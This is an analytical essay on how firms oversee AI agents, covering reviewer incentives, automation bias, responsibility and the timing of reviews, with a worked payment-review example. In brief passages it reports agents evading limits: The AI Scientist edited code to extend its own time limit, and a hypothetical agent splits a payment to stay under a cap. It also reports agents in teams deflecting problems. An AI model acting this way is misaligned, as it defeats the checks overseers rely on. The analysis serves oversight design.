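In the payment example, a worse agent can lead to better final work. At a pay rate of 5, Anna gives her full attention to an agent that is wrong 20% of the time, so she catches every error. If the agent is wrong only 10% of the time, she gives it half her attention and misses 50 errors per 1,000 payments.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this possibility with 181 professional recruiters. He hired them through a freelance platform at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 résumés for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The résumés described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

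He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no tool or with an AI tool that was right almost always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. He told those with a tool how accurate it was. They judged four résumés without help and eight with the tool, learning after each whether they had been right, and then 32 more without feedback. The main results come from those 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

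Recruiters followed the 85% tool about 74% of the time and the 75% tool about 53% of the time. Recruiters with the 75% tool also spent about ten seconds longer on each résumé than the 20 seconds taken by recruiters with no tool. So people responded to the known error rate. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), an experiment with 577 people who could use AI to make diagrams, participants likewise used the AI less when they saw it make more errors.

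Dell'Acqua's best-known conclusion, that recruiters with the better tool made worse decisions, has weaker support. Recruiters without a tool were right 72.3% of the time. The 85%-accurate tool raised that by 2.1 percentage points and the 75%-accurate tool by 3.1. The difference between the two tools could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The weaker tool's advantage is clearer on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but is still borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

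The recruiters with the 85% tool were right about 74% of the time, but could have reached about 85% by accepting every recommendation. Inattention can't be the only reason for the gap, because they must also have rejected a lot of good advice. They spent about as long on each résumé as recruiters with no tool. The experiment's clearest result is that a visibly weak tool makes people look harder.

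Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and colleagues in which radiologists did about equally well with and without an AI tool, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and did not account for the fact that they and the AI were often using the same evidence. A firm that assumes its reviewers trust the AI too much could therefore make their decisions worse by urging them to override it more often.

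The HBS AI Institute has revisited the recruiter experiment as a lesson about AI agents, but the comparison is loose. The recruiters saw one recommendation at a time, with error rates of 15% or 25% in the two main groups, whereas Anna's agent errs 2% of the time and has already prepared the payment when she sees it.

### A direct test of paying people to think

Dell'Acqua offered every recruiter the same bonus, so his experiment can't show how different pay would have affected them. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues varied the pay in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025). They gave 180 people up to 30 distorted images to classify in five minutes. For each image, participants could accept the AI's answer or classify it themselves.

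One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they chose to solve the image and got it right. The third also earned 3 pence per correct answer, but got a 6 pence bonus only for correctly solving images where the AI had low confidence. The maximum payout was the same for all three groups.

| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Accuracy | Images completed |
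|---|---|---|---|
| Same pay either way | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus for solving any image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only where AI confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright, but much of the change was pretence. In the group with a bonus on every image, people chose to solve the image themselves and then submitted the AI's answer 38% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. One participant admitted doing this "in order to receive the bonus".

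The targeted bonus worked better. On images where people tend to outperform the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point. Holstein and colleagues report this overall gain as statistically significant, but each group classified only about 1,500 images, which by an ordinary calculation gives a margin of error of around three points. A firm with a long queue might not consider the result an improvement, because people with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying the averages in the table gives about 15.4 correct images per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus.

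Holstein and colleagues provide the most direct evidence here on pay, from online participants who earned pennies for sorting pictures. Their results support paying for attention where errors are likely, and are evidence against paying for the appearance of independent work. They didn't test planted errors, reviewers inside a firm, or agents that take actions.

A firm could also make checking easier instead of paying more. In the payment example, halving the cost of effort doubles the detection rate at any given pay. Cachon likewise expects anything that makes inspection faster or easier to improve results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), however, reports that a new display showing a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. They may have used the display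 to save time rather than to check more carefully, as a reviewer with no reward for extra care would.

### Pride and blame

These models leave out most of the reasons people do their jobs well. Anna may take pride in her work or dread having to explain a missing €50,000. Whether these motives solve the problem depends on what she cares about.

If the reviewer gets satisfaction worth m units from each error she stops, her effort becomes (R + m)p, which still shrinks as errors become rarer. If she instead values careful checking whether or not she finds an error, and this is worth v units at full effort, her effort is Rp + v, and v stays the same however good the agent gets. A firm that praises only spectacular catches encourages the first motive, whose effect shrinks as the agent improves.

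Fear of blame also shrinks as the error rate falls, because a manager can blame Anna only for an error that she missed and somebody later found. Severe enough consequences can keep that fear strong, but they may also make her reject good payments to protect herself. Her manager's reasons to stay informed also matter, because someone has to notice the errors she misses.

The recruiter experiment gives some reason to doubt the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's claim that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, though the claim is a plausible reading of a theoretical result. Recruiters whose tool was right more than 99% of the time had almost nothing to gain from checking. They still spent about 19 seconds on each résumé, barely less than recruiters with no tool, and followed only about 85% of its recommendations. Something other than the bonus kept them checking,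 which may have been professional habit or just that they had agreed to an hour's work and had no reason to rush. An hour is also too short to show whether the habit would last through a year of nearly perfect recommendations.

### When less checking is the right choice

A more basic objection is that people should check less when errors are rare. If a missed error costs L units and the agent's error rate is p, the effort that best balances the cost of checking against the cost of errors is pL, up to a maximum of 1. With L = 5, the best detection rate is 50% when the agent errs 10% of the time and 10% when it errs 2% of the time. The first two rows of the payment table show the same fall, and missed errors still drop from 50 to 18 per 1,000. For minor mistakes, such as a typing error in an internal note, a firm that insisted on the old detection rate would waste its reviewers' time.

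With L = 1,000, by contrast, full attention is the best choice at both error rates, so checking less leaves the firm worse off. A firm therefore can't tell from a falling detection rate alone whether something has gone wrong. It also needs to know how much it loses from missed errors, including the rare ones that do far more damage than average.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy in which firms decide how much to spend on AI and how much on verifying what it does. Firms in the model don't necessarily spend too little on verification. If each firm's failures hurt only itself, a small coordinated cut in verification could even make society better off. That can change when firms share a common risk, because one firm's verification then also makes losses less likely for others. Anna's duplicate payments mostly hurt her own employer, but errors by an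 agent with access to other companies' systems or customers' money could harm those companies and customers too.

Even where checking matters, people don't have to check every decision. Moehring suggests that firms could automate decisions where the AI is highly confident and send people the harder cases. In the payment example, suppose the agent flags 100 of the 1,000 payments as doubtful and all 20 errors are among them. The error rate in Anna's queue is now 20%, so a pay rate of 2.5 is enough for a 50% detection rate. She still catches 10 errors, but her expected pay is 225 units instead of 24,750.

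This works only if the agent is good at detecting its own mistakes. Anna won't see errors in payments the agent marked as safe, so the firm would still have to recheck a sample of those payments.

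## Who answers for an agent's mistakes

The prospect of blame gives Anna a reason to check payments only if she expects to be blamed herself. When money goes to the wrong account, people could instead blame the manager who set her workload, the IT team that connected the agent to the bank or the developer that built it. They could also blame the agent. That achieves nothing, since an agent has no bonus or job to lose, but it may make everyone else feel less responsible. Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for the way people do less about a problem when others could also deal with it.

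Many firms haven't settled who answers for their AI. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a Wharton study in which managers found it unclear who should be responsible when more autonomous AI systems go wrong. BSI, the British standards organisation, wrote in 2026 that it had seen little evidence that organisations consistently have clear owners for AI.

### Treating an agent as an employee

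In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to review when a firm treats an agent as a member of staff. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their firm lists AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a firm with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to an error by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

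Wiles and colleagues describe a fictional agent called Heath Ledger, which does much the same job as the agent that prepares Anna's payments. It has a job title, a place on the finance team's chart and a monthly performance review. A human manager still has to approve each payment, so her formal authority hasn't changed, but she may start to see a wrong payment as Heath's mistake rather than her own.

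About a week after the survey, Wiles and colleagues gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. ALEX-3 and Alex both reported to the manager and appeared on the department's chart. The documents were the same in all three conditions. The analysis covers the 813 of 857 participating managers who passed an attention check.

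Across all 813 managers, describing the drafter of the documents as an AI employee instead of an AI tool made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Larger differences appeared only among managers whose own firms already listed agents on an organisation chart. The table shows how results changed when managers believed an AI employee had drafted the documents. F1 combines precision with the detection rate.

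| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with AI employee | Firms that list agents: AI tool | Firms that list agents: change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Detection rate | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them money | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
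| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

In firms that list agents, managers who thought they were checking an AI employee's work caught fewer errors, passed more of the work on and felt less responsible for it. One manager said in an interview, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

Accounts differ on how much quality fell. The preliminary March 2026 draft by Wiles and colleagues gives a 16% fall in F1, while the detection rate fell by about 19%, from 37% to 30%. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* repeats the 16% from a July version, and *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), a late November blog post about a retitled version, gives 17%. These differences hardly matter. A more serious problem is that some summaries leave out the null result. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary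 of the researchers' May article in *Harvard Business Review*, says that managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that most managers showed no such effect.

### Why the subgroup result is weaker evidence

Wiles and colleagues randomised which label managers saw, so it is fair to compare managers who saw different labels within firms that list agents. But they didn't randomise which firms list agents, so the experiment can't establish that putting agents on a chart makes managers sensitive to the label. Firms that list agents differ in other ways too. For example, 31% of them have more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the other firms, and their leaders are about twice as likely to describe AI as a teammate. When Wiles and colleagues split the managers by AI use, industry or company size instead, none of these splits produced the same pattern. This makes those explanations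 less likely, but an unmeasured difference could still be responsible.

The group is also small. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at firms that list agents, that makes about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label. The graphs in the draft show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95%. From the standard errors, one can work out 95% intervals for how much more the AI employee label mattered in firms that list agents than in other firms:

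- The extra fall in F1 was between 0.01 and 0.16.
- The extra rise in requests for further review was between 8 and 42 points.
- The extra change in responsibility assigned to oneself was between a fall of 20 points and a rise of less than one.

The rise in requests for further review is therefore the most certain result, and the shift in responsibility, which is supposed to explain the other two results, is the least certain.

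Researchers who find no average effect can often find one in some subgroup if they try enough of them, so it matters whether they planned the split in advance. The public part of the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), doesn't mention firms that list agents, and Heil notes that this was not the primary split in the researchers' plan. But they had a sensible reason for choosing it, since calling software an employee probably means little to someone whose firm has never done so.

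Another doubt is that the labels implied different lengths of service. Managers in the AI tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had joined the team six months earlier. A manager might reasonably check an assistant less after six months without serious problems. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers in firms that list agents did not check his work less. Their F1 score was 0.05 higher than with the AI tool, and they asked for less further review. So reviewing a subordinate's work doesn't seem to make people careless in general. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee neither as a tool whose output is their own work nor as a junior colleague whom they must supervise.

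Unlike most research on firms and AI, this experiment measures oversight itself, using experienced managers and known errors. But it covers only 20 minutes of checking documents for a fictional company, with no payments or other actions to stop. The label may do no harm in most firms, but the evidence gives firms that already list agents a reason to be careful. Firms would also lose little by avoiding the label, since it had no detectable effect on managers' wish to adopt AI tools.

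### When a second reviewer replaces the first

Asking a colleague to take another look seems careful, and it also protects the person who asks. If the payment turns out to be wrong, Anna can say she didn't approve it alone. In the experiment, 98% of managers in the comparison group requested an additional reviewer when doing so was free. Wiles and colleagues therefore added a version with money at stake. Managers who requested review earned a reward if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught most of them. Fewer than half of managers then requested it. The 22-point rise in firms that list agents comes from this version.

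Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, called the behaviour "passing the buck" in an interview with Rogelberg (2026) for *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. The data also support a kinder interpretation. In firms that list agents, the AI employee label made managers about 17 points more likely to choose correctly whether to ask for help, which meant asking after checking badly and not asking after checking well. On average they had missed about 70% of the errors, so many were right to ask, but the problem was that they had checked so badly.

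Second reviews may not make up for the errors that managers miss under the AI employee label. Wiles and colleagues didn't measure what happened after a manager asked for further review, but their figures allow a rough calculation. In firms that list agents, managers caught 37% of errors with the AI tool label, and 50% asked for further review. With the AI employee label, they caught 30%, and 72% asked. If second reviewers catch 37% of the errors that reach them, both arrangements catch about 49% in total, but the AI employee label needs 44% more second reviews. Second reviewers could plausibly catch less than 37%, because somebody has already overlooked these errors, and the firm would then catch fewer errors in total with the AI employee label. The calculation assumes that managers who ask for further review have missed no more errors than those who don't. They had probably missed more,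 which makes a second review somewhat more useful.

It also assumes that the second reviewer tries just as hard as if nobody had checked before. The pay model from the previous section suggests otherwise. There, a pay rate (R) of 25 and an error rate (p) of 2% led Anna to choose an effort of e = Rp, which caught 50% of errors. Suppose the firm adds an equally capable colleague and pays both of them 25 units for every item that ends up correct. Anna's effort now makes a difference only when her colleague would have missed the error, so she chooses:

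e = Rp × (1 − colleague's detection rate)

Her colleague reasons the same way, and both settle on catching one-third of the errors. Together they catch 1 − (2/3 × 2/3), or about 56%. The firm has roughly doubled its pay bill to stop 11 of the 20 errors in each 1,000 payments instead of 10. If both had kept working as hard as Anna did alone, they would have stopped 15.

Both people in this example are responding sensibly to the fact that someone else is also checking, and neither is lazy or dishonest. The firm can avoid the problem by rewarding each reviewer for the planted errors she catches herself, because her colleague's work then has no effect on her reward. It can also hide from the second reviewer whether anyone has already checked an item.

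Wiles and colleagues recommend minimum standards for important reviews and rules for passing work on that add to careful checking. For Anna, this could mean writing down what she has compared and what still worries her before she sends a payment to a colleague. A note such as "The supplier's bank details changed on Tuesday and I can't reach them" gives the colleague something to investigate. A bare request for a second opinion mostly passes the payment to someone else. But the firm shouldn't make asking so unpleasant that people stop. The experiment's scheme of rewarding justified requests and charging for unnecessary ones is attractive, but a firm can copy it only if it already measures detection rates.

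### What reviewers think they answer for

A reviewer can take responsibility seriously and still ignore a whole class of errors. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In it, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. The recommendations came either from a system programmed to be fair or from a generic one that discriminated. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with some of the participants and with policymakers and experts on fair AI.

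Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Their overrides did not prevent discrimination, because they were as ready to go against the fair system as the discriminatory one. A log would still make this look like vigorous oversight, since it would show people overriding the AI in 45% of cases. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, had earlier described participants as having "largely ignored" the AI's advice. Changing the AI did more good than having a person oversee it, because people who used the fair system made decisions with less gender bias, although their own prejudices still affected the results.

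One reason may be that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, as they did in the interviews. Their comments also pointed to a need for guidance on when to override the AI. The interviews are weaker evidence than the experiment because they rely on what volunteers said about their decisions, but the explanation is plausible. Someone who answers to an employer for the quality of new hires or the repayment of loans will look for mistakes that affect those results, and an unfair rejection usually does the employer no harm that anyone notices.

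The same thing could happen in Anna's department. If her manager complains about duplicate payments but never about late ones, she will learn to spot duplicates. The agent could pay small suppliers three weeks late all year and she might never object, even though she is conscientious and knows she is responsible for the queue. Naming a responsible person helps with such errors only if the firm also specifies that she answers for harm to outsiders.

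A firm that tells reviewers to watch for unfairness has to settle what counts as unfair before it can count their mistakes or hold them responsible. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that human oversight under the EU's AI Act covers the protection of fundamental rights as well as errors of accuracy. But it is unclear whether a reviewer at the deployer has to accept the developer's interpretation of fairness, and people's views of what makes a hiring decision fair may change over time.

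The main results combine data from Germany and Italy, so they do not show that workplaces in the two countries differ. The study also tested recommendations rather than agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. A person reviewing such an agent may see only the candidates it ranked highly, which would make discrimination even harder to notice than in the experiment.

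### One named owner for each agent

Wiles's main advice to firms is that "every agent is owned by a person," as she told HRD, and that this person should be responsible if the agent does something wrong. Nobody can then assume that the agent's errors are someone else's job. Wiles and colleagues also cite earlier research on accountability, which found that people examine evidence more carefully when they expect others to evaluate their judgement.

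Their experiment didn't test this remedy, and one detail gives some reason to doubt it. Managers in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 was their direct report, so each was already its named supervisor. Those in firms that list agents still gave more of the responsibility to the AI. Naming an owner on a chart may therefore do little unless she knows someone will ask her about the agent's mistakes, for example at a monthly meeting where she has to present its detected errors and the latest planted-error test results.

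The closest thing to a direct test of naming one responsible party was run on AI agents rather than people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that agents working in teams checked less than single agents and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, while group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Diffusion of responsibility thus appears even among AI agents, but they don't worry about their careers or resent unfair blame, so naming a lead may work differently with staff.

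The main objection to named owners is that they may be blamed unfairly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In her analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The legal scholar Melanie Fink similarly calls a human overseer who absorbs legal responsibility a "liability sponge".

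In the organisation-chart experiment, responsibility moved from people to the machine. That experiment measured how responsible managers felt just after checking, whereas Elish is concerned with whom others blame after an accident. In the same firm, managers can feel less responsible for an agent's work and still be blamed when it goes wrong. Anna might check a payment loosely because she thinks of it as the agent's work, then discover when the money disappears that her name is the only one on the approval. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between the responsibility people perceive and the responsibility a firm can enforce.

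O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, warns that agents could become a convenient place to dump blame for bad human decisions, incentives and oversight. A junior owner such as Anna would be just as convenient. If the firm blames either one, nobody has to ask who bought the agent, who gave it access to the bank or who decided that one person could review 1,000 payments a week.

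Anna might also find it hard to defend herself. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) points out that the people who operate an AI system may have too little control over its learned behaviour to be blamed. She could argue that months of correct payments had led her to trust the agent too much, a tendency called automation bias. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove that this bias affected a decision. Few employees could arrange expert testimony for a disciplinary meeting.

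Unfair blame would hurt the firm as well as Anna. In the earlier example, where a wrongly held payment cost €40, she should have rejected any payment with more than about a 4% chance of being wrong. Suppose she fears for her job and would pay €10,000 to avoid being the person who let an error through. Her threshold drops to about 0.4%. A payment she knows nothing about has a 2% chance of being wrong, so she will hold every payment until she finds something that reassures her. Suppliers would wait for their money, and the firm would lose much of the benefit of using an agent. If she can pass payments to a colleague without consequence to herself, she will do that instead.

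Punishing individual misses also makes little sense statistically. A reviewer who catches 90% of the 20 errors that reach her each week is far better than most of the people in the studies so far, but she still misses about 100 a year. Disciplining her for the one that happened to cost €50,000 would be unfair, unless she had skipped a check that the firm required and had given her time to do. Her detection rate over a few hundred planted errors is much better evidence of how well she does her job.

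These objections are convincing against making a reviewer like Anna the owner by default, but much weaker against having an owner at all. Without an owner, nobody at the firm has the job of noticing that the agent keeps making the same mistake. A sensible arrangement would make people answer for what they control. Anna would answer for doing the agreed checks on the payments she sees and for reporting problems. The owner would answer for the agent's permissions, its error rate and whether it should be running at all. If Anna had too little time to do the checks, whoever set her workload would answer for that.

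An owner also has to be able to keep up with her agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that a crucial question for human oversight is how many agents one expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue. A firm that lists one head of department as the owner of 60 agents satisfies the rule on paper, but she probably couldn't say what most of them did last week.

A firm can test a proposed owner by asking whether she could switch the agent off this afternoon without anyone's permission, and what would happen to her if that turned out to be a mistake. If she would need her boss's permission, the boss should be the owner.

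## How review work is scheduled, staffed and timed

Whoever sets Anna's workload decides when she reviews the agent's work and how long she has to do it. She could set limits before the agent starts, approve each payment before it goes out, watch the agent while it runs, or go through its records the following week. She sees different things at each point, so even if she is careful, she can miss an error because the firm scheduled her review at the wrong time.

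Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), studied these options in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. They argue that effective oversight requires knowing what the agent can and can't do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done. In the systems they observed, builders had put most of their effort into intervention, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of the agent's work.

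### Limits set before the agent starts

In what Passi and Singh call steering, a person decides which files and services the agent may use, how much it may spend and which actions need approval, and gives it instructions and background. At this stage the person sees only the task and the settings, so they can rule out only the errors they have thought of. For example, a cap of €10,000 per payment applies consistently at any hour, but it won't stop a €9,000 payment to the wrong company.

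The laboratory team argued about how much to tell an agent in advance. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. In one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt made it process more text and so cost more to run. The scientists also worried that a detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into what was supposed to be a test. A firm doesn't mind giving the agent the solution, but an employee who writes out the rules for every supplier has already done much of the work that the agent was supposed to save.

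Limits also have to be kept where the agent can't change them. Passi and Singh recall that when Sakana AI tested a research agent called The AI Scientist in 2024, some experiments ran over their time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiments.

### Approval before an action

An approver sees a proposed action before it takes effect, usually with a short explanation from the agent. Approval works well for catching errors that are visible in a single action, such as a wrong amount or an unfamiliar bank account, but badly when each step looks reasonable by itself. An agent that splits a €30,000 invoice into three payments to stay within the €10,000 cap may get three approvals from someone who would have questioned the full amount.

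Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking through frequent requests stop paying close attention to them. One of their remedies is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the reviewer all the changes together. Anna might spot a duplicate if she saw a supplier's 12 payments side by side, but not if they reached her one at a time over two days. But grouping the payments also lets her approve all 12 with one click.

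Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's. Anna would read the invoice and type in the amount and account number, and the software would compare her entry with the agent's. Checking every payment this way would take too long, but the method is attractive for a few large ones because the details are hard to enter without looking at the invoice.

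### Monitoring while the agent works

A person who monitors an agent sees its plan and a running log of its actions. She can notice that it is repeating a failed step or has strayed from the plan, and stop it before the damage grows. She has to be fast, though. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took nine seconds. Passi and Singh consider monitoring harder than auditing because the reviewer has to take in just as much information while it is still changing. They therefore recommend showing her a few cues that would reveal a serious failure, instead of everything the agent does.

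A researcher identified as Ryo had a cue like this for a task in which agents classified a fruit fly's leg as planted on the ground or swinging through the air. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the lines rise and fall together, something has gone wrong.

The plot takes only a moment to read, but it doesn't reveal every error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

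Something similar could happen to Anna. Suppose she watches the total value of the day's payments. If the agent's list of suppliers slips by one row against its list of bank accounts, hundreds of payments will go to the wrong companies, but the total will still be correct. A better cue would be the number of payments to an account the firm has never used for that supplier, which might be three on a normal day.

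### Audit afterwards

An auditor sees the finished work and the record of how the agent did it. She can compare many cases without delaying any, and she can find errors in method that don't show in the result. At the laboratory, for example, agents had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off, by averaging the speeds for each fly and then for the group. One agent used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the final numbers were within the permitted margin and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found that the answer was "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only when they examined the agent's steps.

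Anna's agent could make the same kind of mistake by copying last month's amount for a regular bill. If the bill is €2,400 both times, an approver who compares the payment with the invoice will correctly let it through. An auditor could see that the agent never opened the invoice, and could fix the problem before the price goes up.

The two main weaknesses of audit are that it comes after any harm and that the records can be too long to use. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents were asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A firm could instead ask the agent to summarise its reasoning, but such summaries can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

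### How far a laboratory resembles a firm

Most of the differences between Passi and Singh's laboratory and Anna's department make review easier in the laboratory. The team sets tasks it can repeat, knows roughly what the right answer looks like, and studies the records after each run instead of watching continuously. No supplier is waiting for money. The scientists are also experts who are there to find the agents' faults, so motive, which isn't one of the four components, is hardly a problem.

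If people in that position can at first accept the single-fly result, an ordinary finance team would probably accept a similar one. But the fieldwork doesn't measure how often this happens. Passi and Singh also advise firms to provide dedicated time, training and staff for oversight, and to specify who can halt an agent or revoke its access. The advice is sensible, but they inferred it from laboratory work and did not test it in a company.

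### What Anna can do in 20 hours

Suppose Anna's other work leaves her 20 hours a week to review the 1,000 payments. That gives her 72 seconds for each. A proper check, in which she opens the invoice and purchase order and confirms the bank details, takes six minutes, so she can do only 200.

To compare the ways she could use her time, assume that a proper check catches 90% of errors and a 72-second skim catches 25%. As in the earlier example, 20 payments are wrong, and together they cost the firm €20,000. Errors are equally common in large and small payments, so the largest 200 payments contain four errors, but those four account for €16,000 of the loss.

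| How Anna uses her 20 hours | Payments checked | Errors stopped | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims every payment | 1,000 | 5 | €5,000 |
| Properly checks a random fifth | 200 | 3.6 | €3,600 |
| Properly checks the largest fifth | 200 | 3.6 | €14,400 |

Skimming every payment stops the most errors here, and it stops more than checking a random fifth of payments whenever a skim catches more than 18% of errors. To prevent as much loss as properly checking the largest payments, however, a skim would have to catch 72% of errors. Using a single catch rate for all errors also makes skimming look better than it is. Anna might notice a repeated invoice number in a few seconds, but she can't phone a supplier about a changed bank account in 72 seconds, so she could catch half the duplicates and none of the frauds.

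Size is only a rough guide to risk, because a firm can get some payments back. A better method is to estimate the expected loss by multiplying the amount by the chance that the payment is wrong and the share the firm could not recover. A €20,000 payment to a supplier the firm has used for ten years, with a 2% chance of error and 5% of the money unrecoverable, has an expected loss of €20. A €3,000 payment to an account that changed yesterday, with a 10% chance of error and 90% unrecoverable, has an expected loss of €270, so Anna should check it first.

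The firm could also hire more reviewers. Checking every payment properly would take 100 hours a week, or five people working Anna's hours. Anna's 20 hours save €720 an hour if she spends them on the largest fifth of payments. The other 80 hours would prevent another €3,600 of losses, or €45 an hour. That may be close to what a finance employee costs, so a firm could reasonably decide either way. Before hiring anyone, the firm should use ordinary software for comparisons that need no judgement, such as searching for repeated invoice numbers.

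Reviewers may not set priorities like this unless somebody tells them to. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds each. The participants, who came from psychology and computer science, often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer the AI graded too generously, or concentrating on borderline cases. They also liked focusing on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but the errors may be elsewhere. These findings describe how participants felt about the work, not how many errors each approach caught.

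Anna has another reason to skim. If her manager will blame her for any wrong payment, she won't choose to leave 800 payments unopened. The firm has to make that decision for her and record those payments as released without review. Listing them in the log as approved by Anna would make her review of them nominal, because she opened only a sample of the payments.

It should also give the smaller payments some protection, since a fraudster who learns the cut-off can stay below it. Each week, Anna could check the 180 riskiest payments and 20 drawn at random from the other 820. Over a year she would check 1,040 of these lower-risk payments, enough to estimate their error rate to within about one percentage point.

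### Attention, fatigue and fading skill

The calculation assumes that Anna's two-hundredth check is as good as her first. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it probably isn't, because "oversight degrades the overseer." People who supervise agents for long periods get tired, lose track of what the system is doing and forget how to do the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. After two years of approving payments, Anna may get an invoice with an unusual tax treatment that the agent can't handle and find that she has forgotten the rule.

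The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues summarise other people's research and do not measure reviewers' performance. They cite software developers who found supervising agents dull, one of whom called the work "stultifying", and early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between parts of the brain. Neither finding shows how often reviewers detect problems. Passi also co-wrote this paper, the laboratory study and the earlier study based on interviews with 17 developers, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between three independent teams would be.

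Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks people to authorise actions within a plan that is still unfolding. This explains why overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't get better at it. Researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months to find out whether they improve.

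A firm can check for fatigue with the planted errors it already uses. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors in the first half of a shift and 50% in the second. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 390 planted errors in each half. At 20 a week per reviewer, Anna would need about nine months, but five reviewers could do it in eight weeks. The firm could pool their results without scoring anyone individually.

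Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed planted errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. But even four misses in a row may be due to chance. A reviewer who normally catches half of the planted errors will miss all of any given four one time in sixteen.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on approvals from tired reviewers, the agents could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is a hypothesis, but a deployer can make a similar mistake without training the agent at all, by treating a month of quick approvals as a reason to give it more freedom.

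### How many agents one person can supervise

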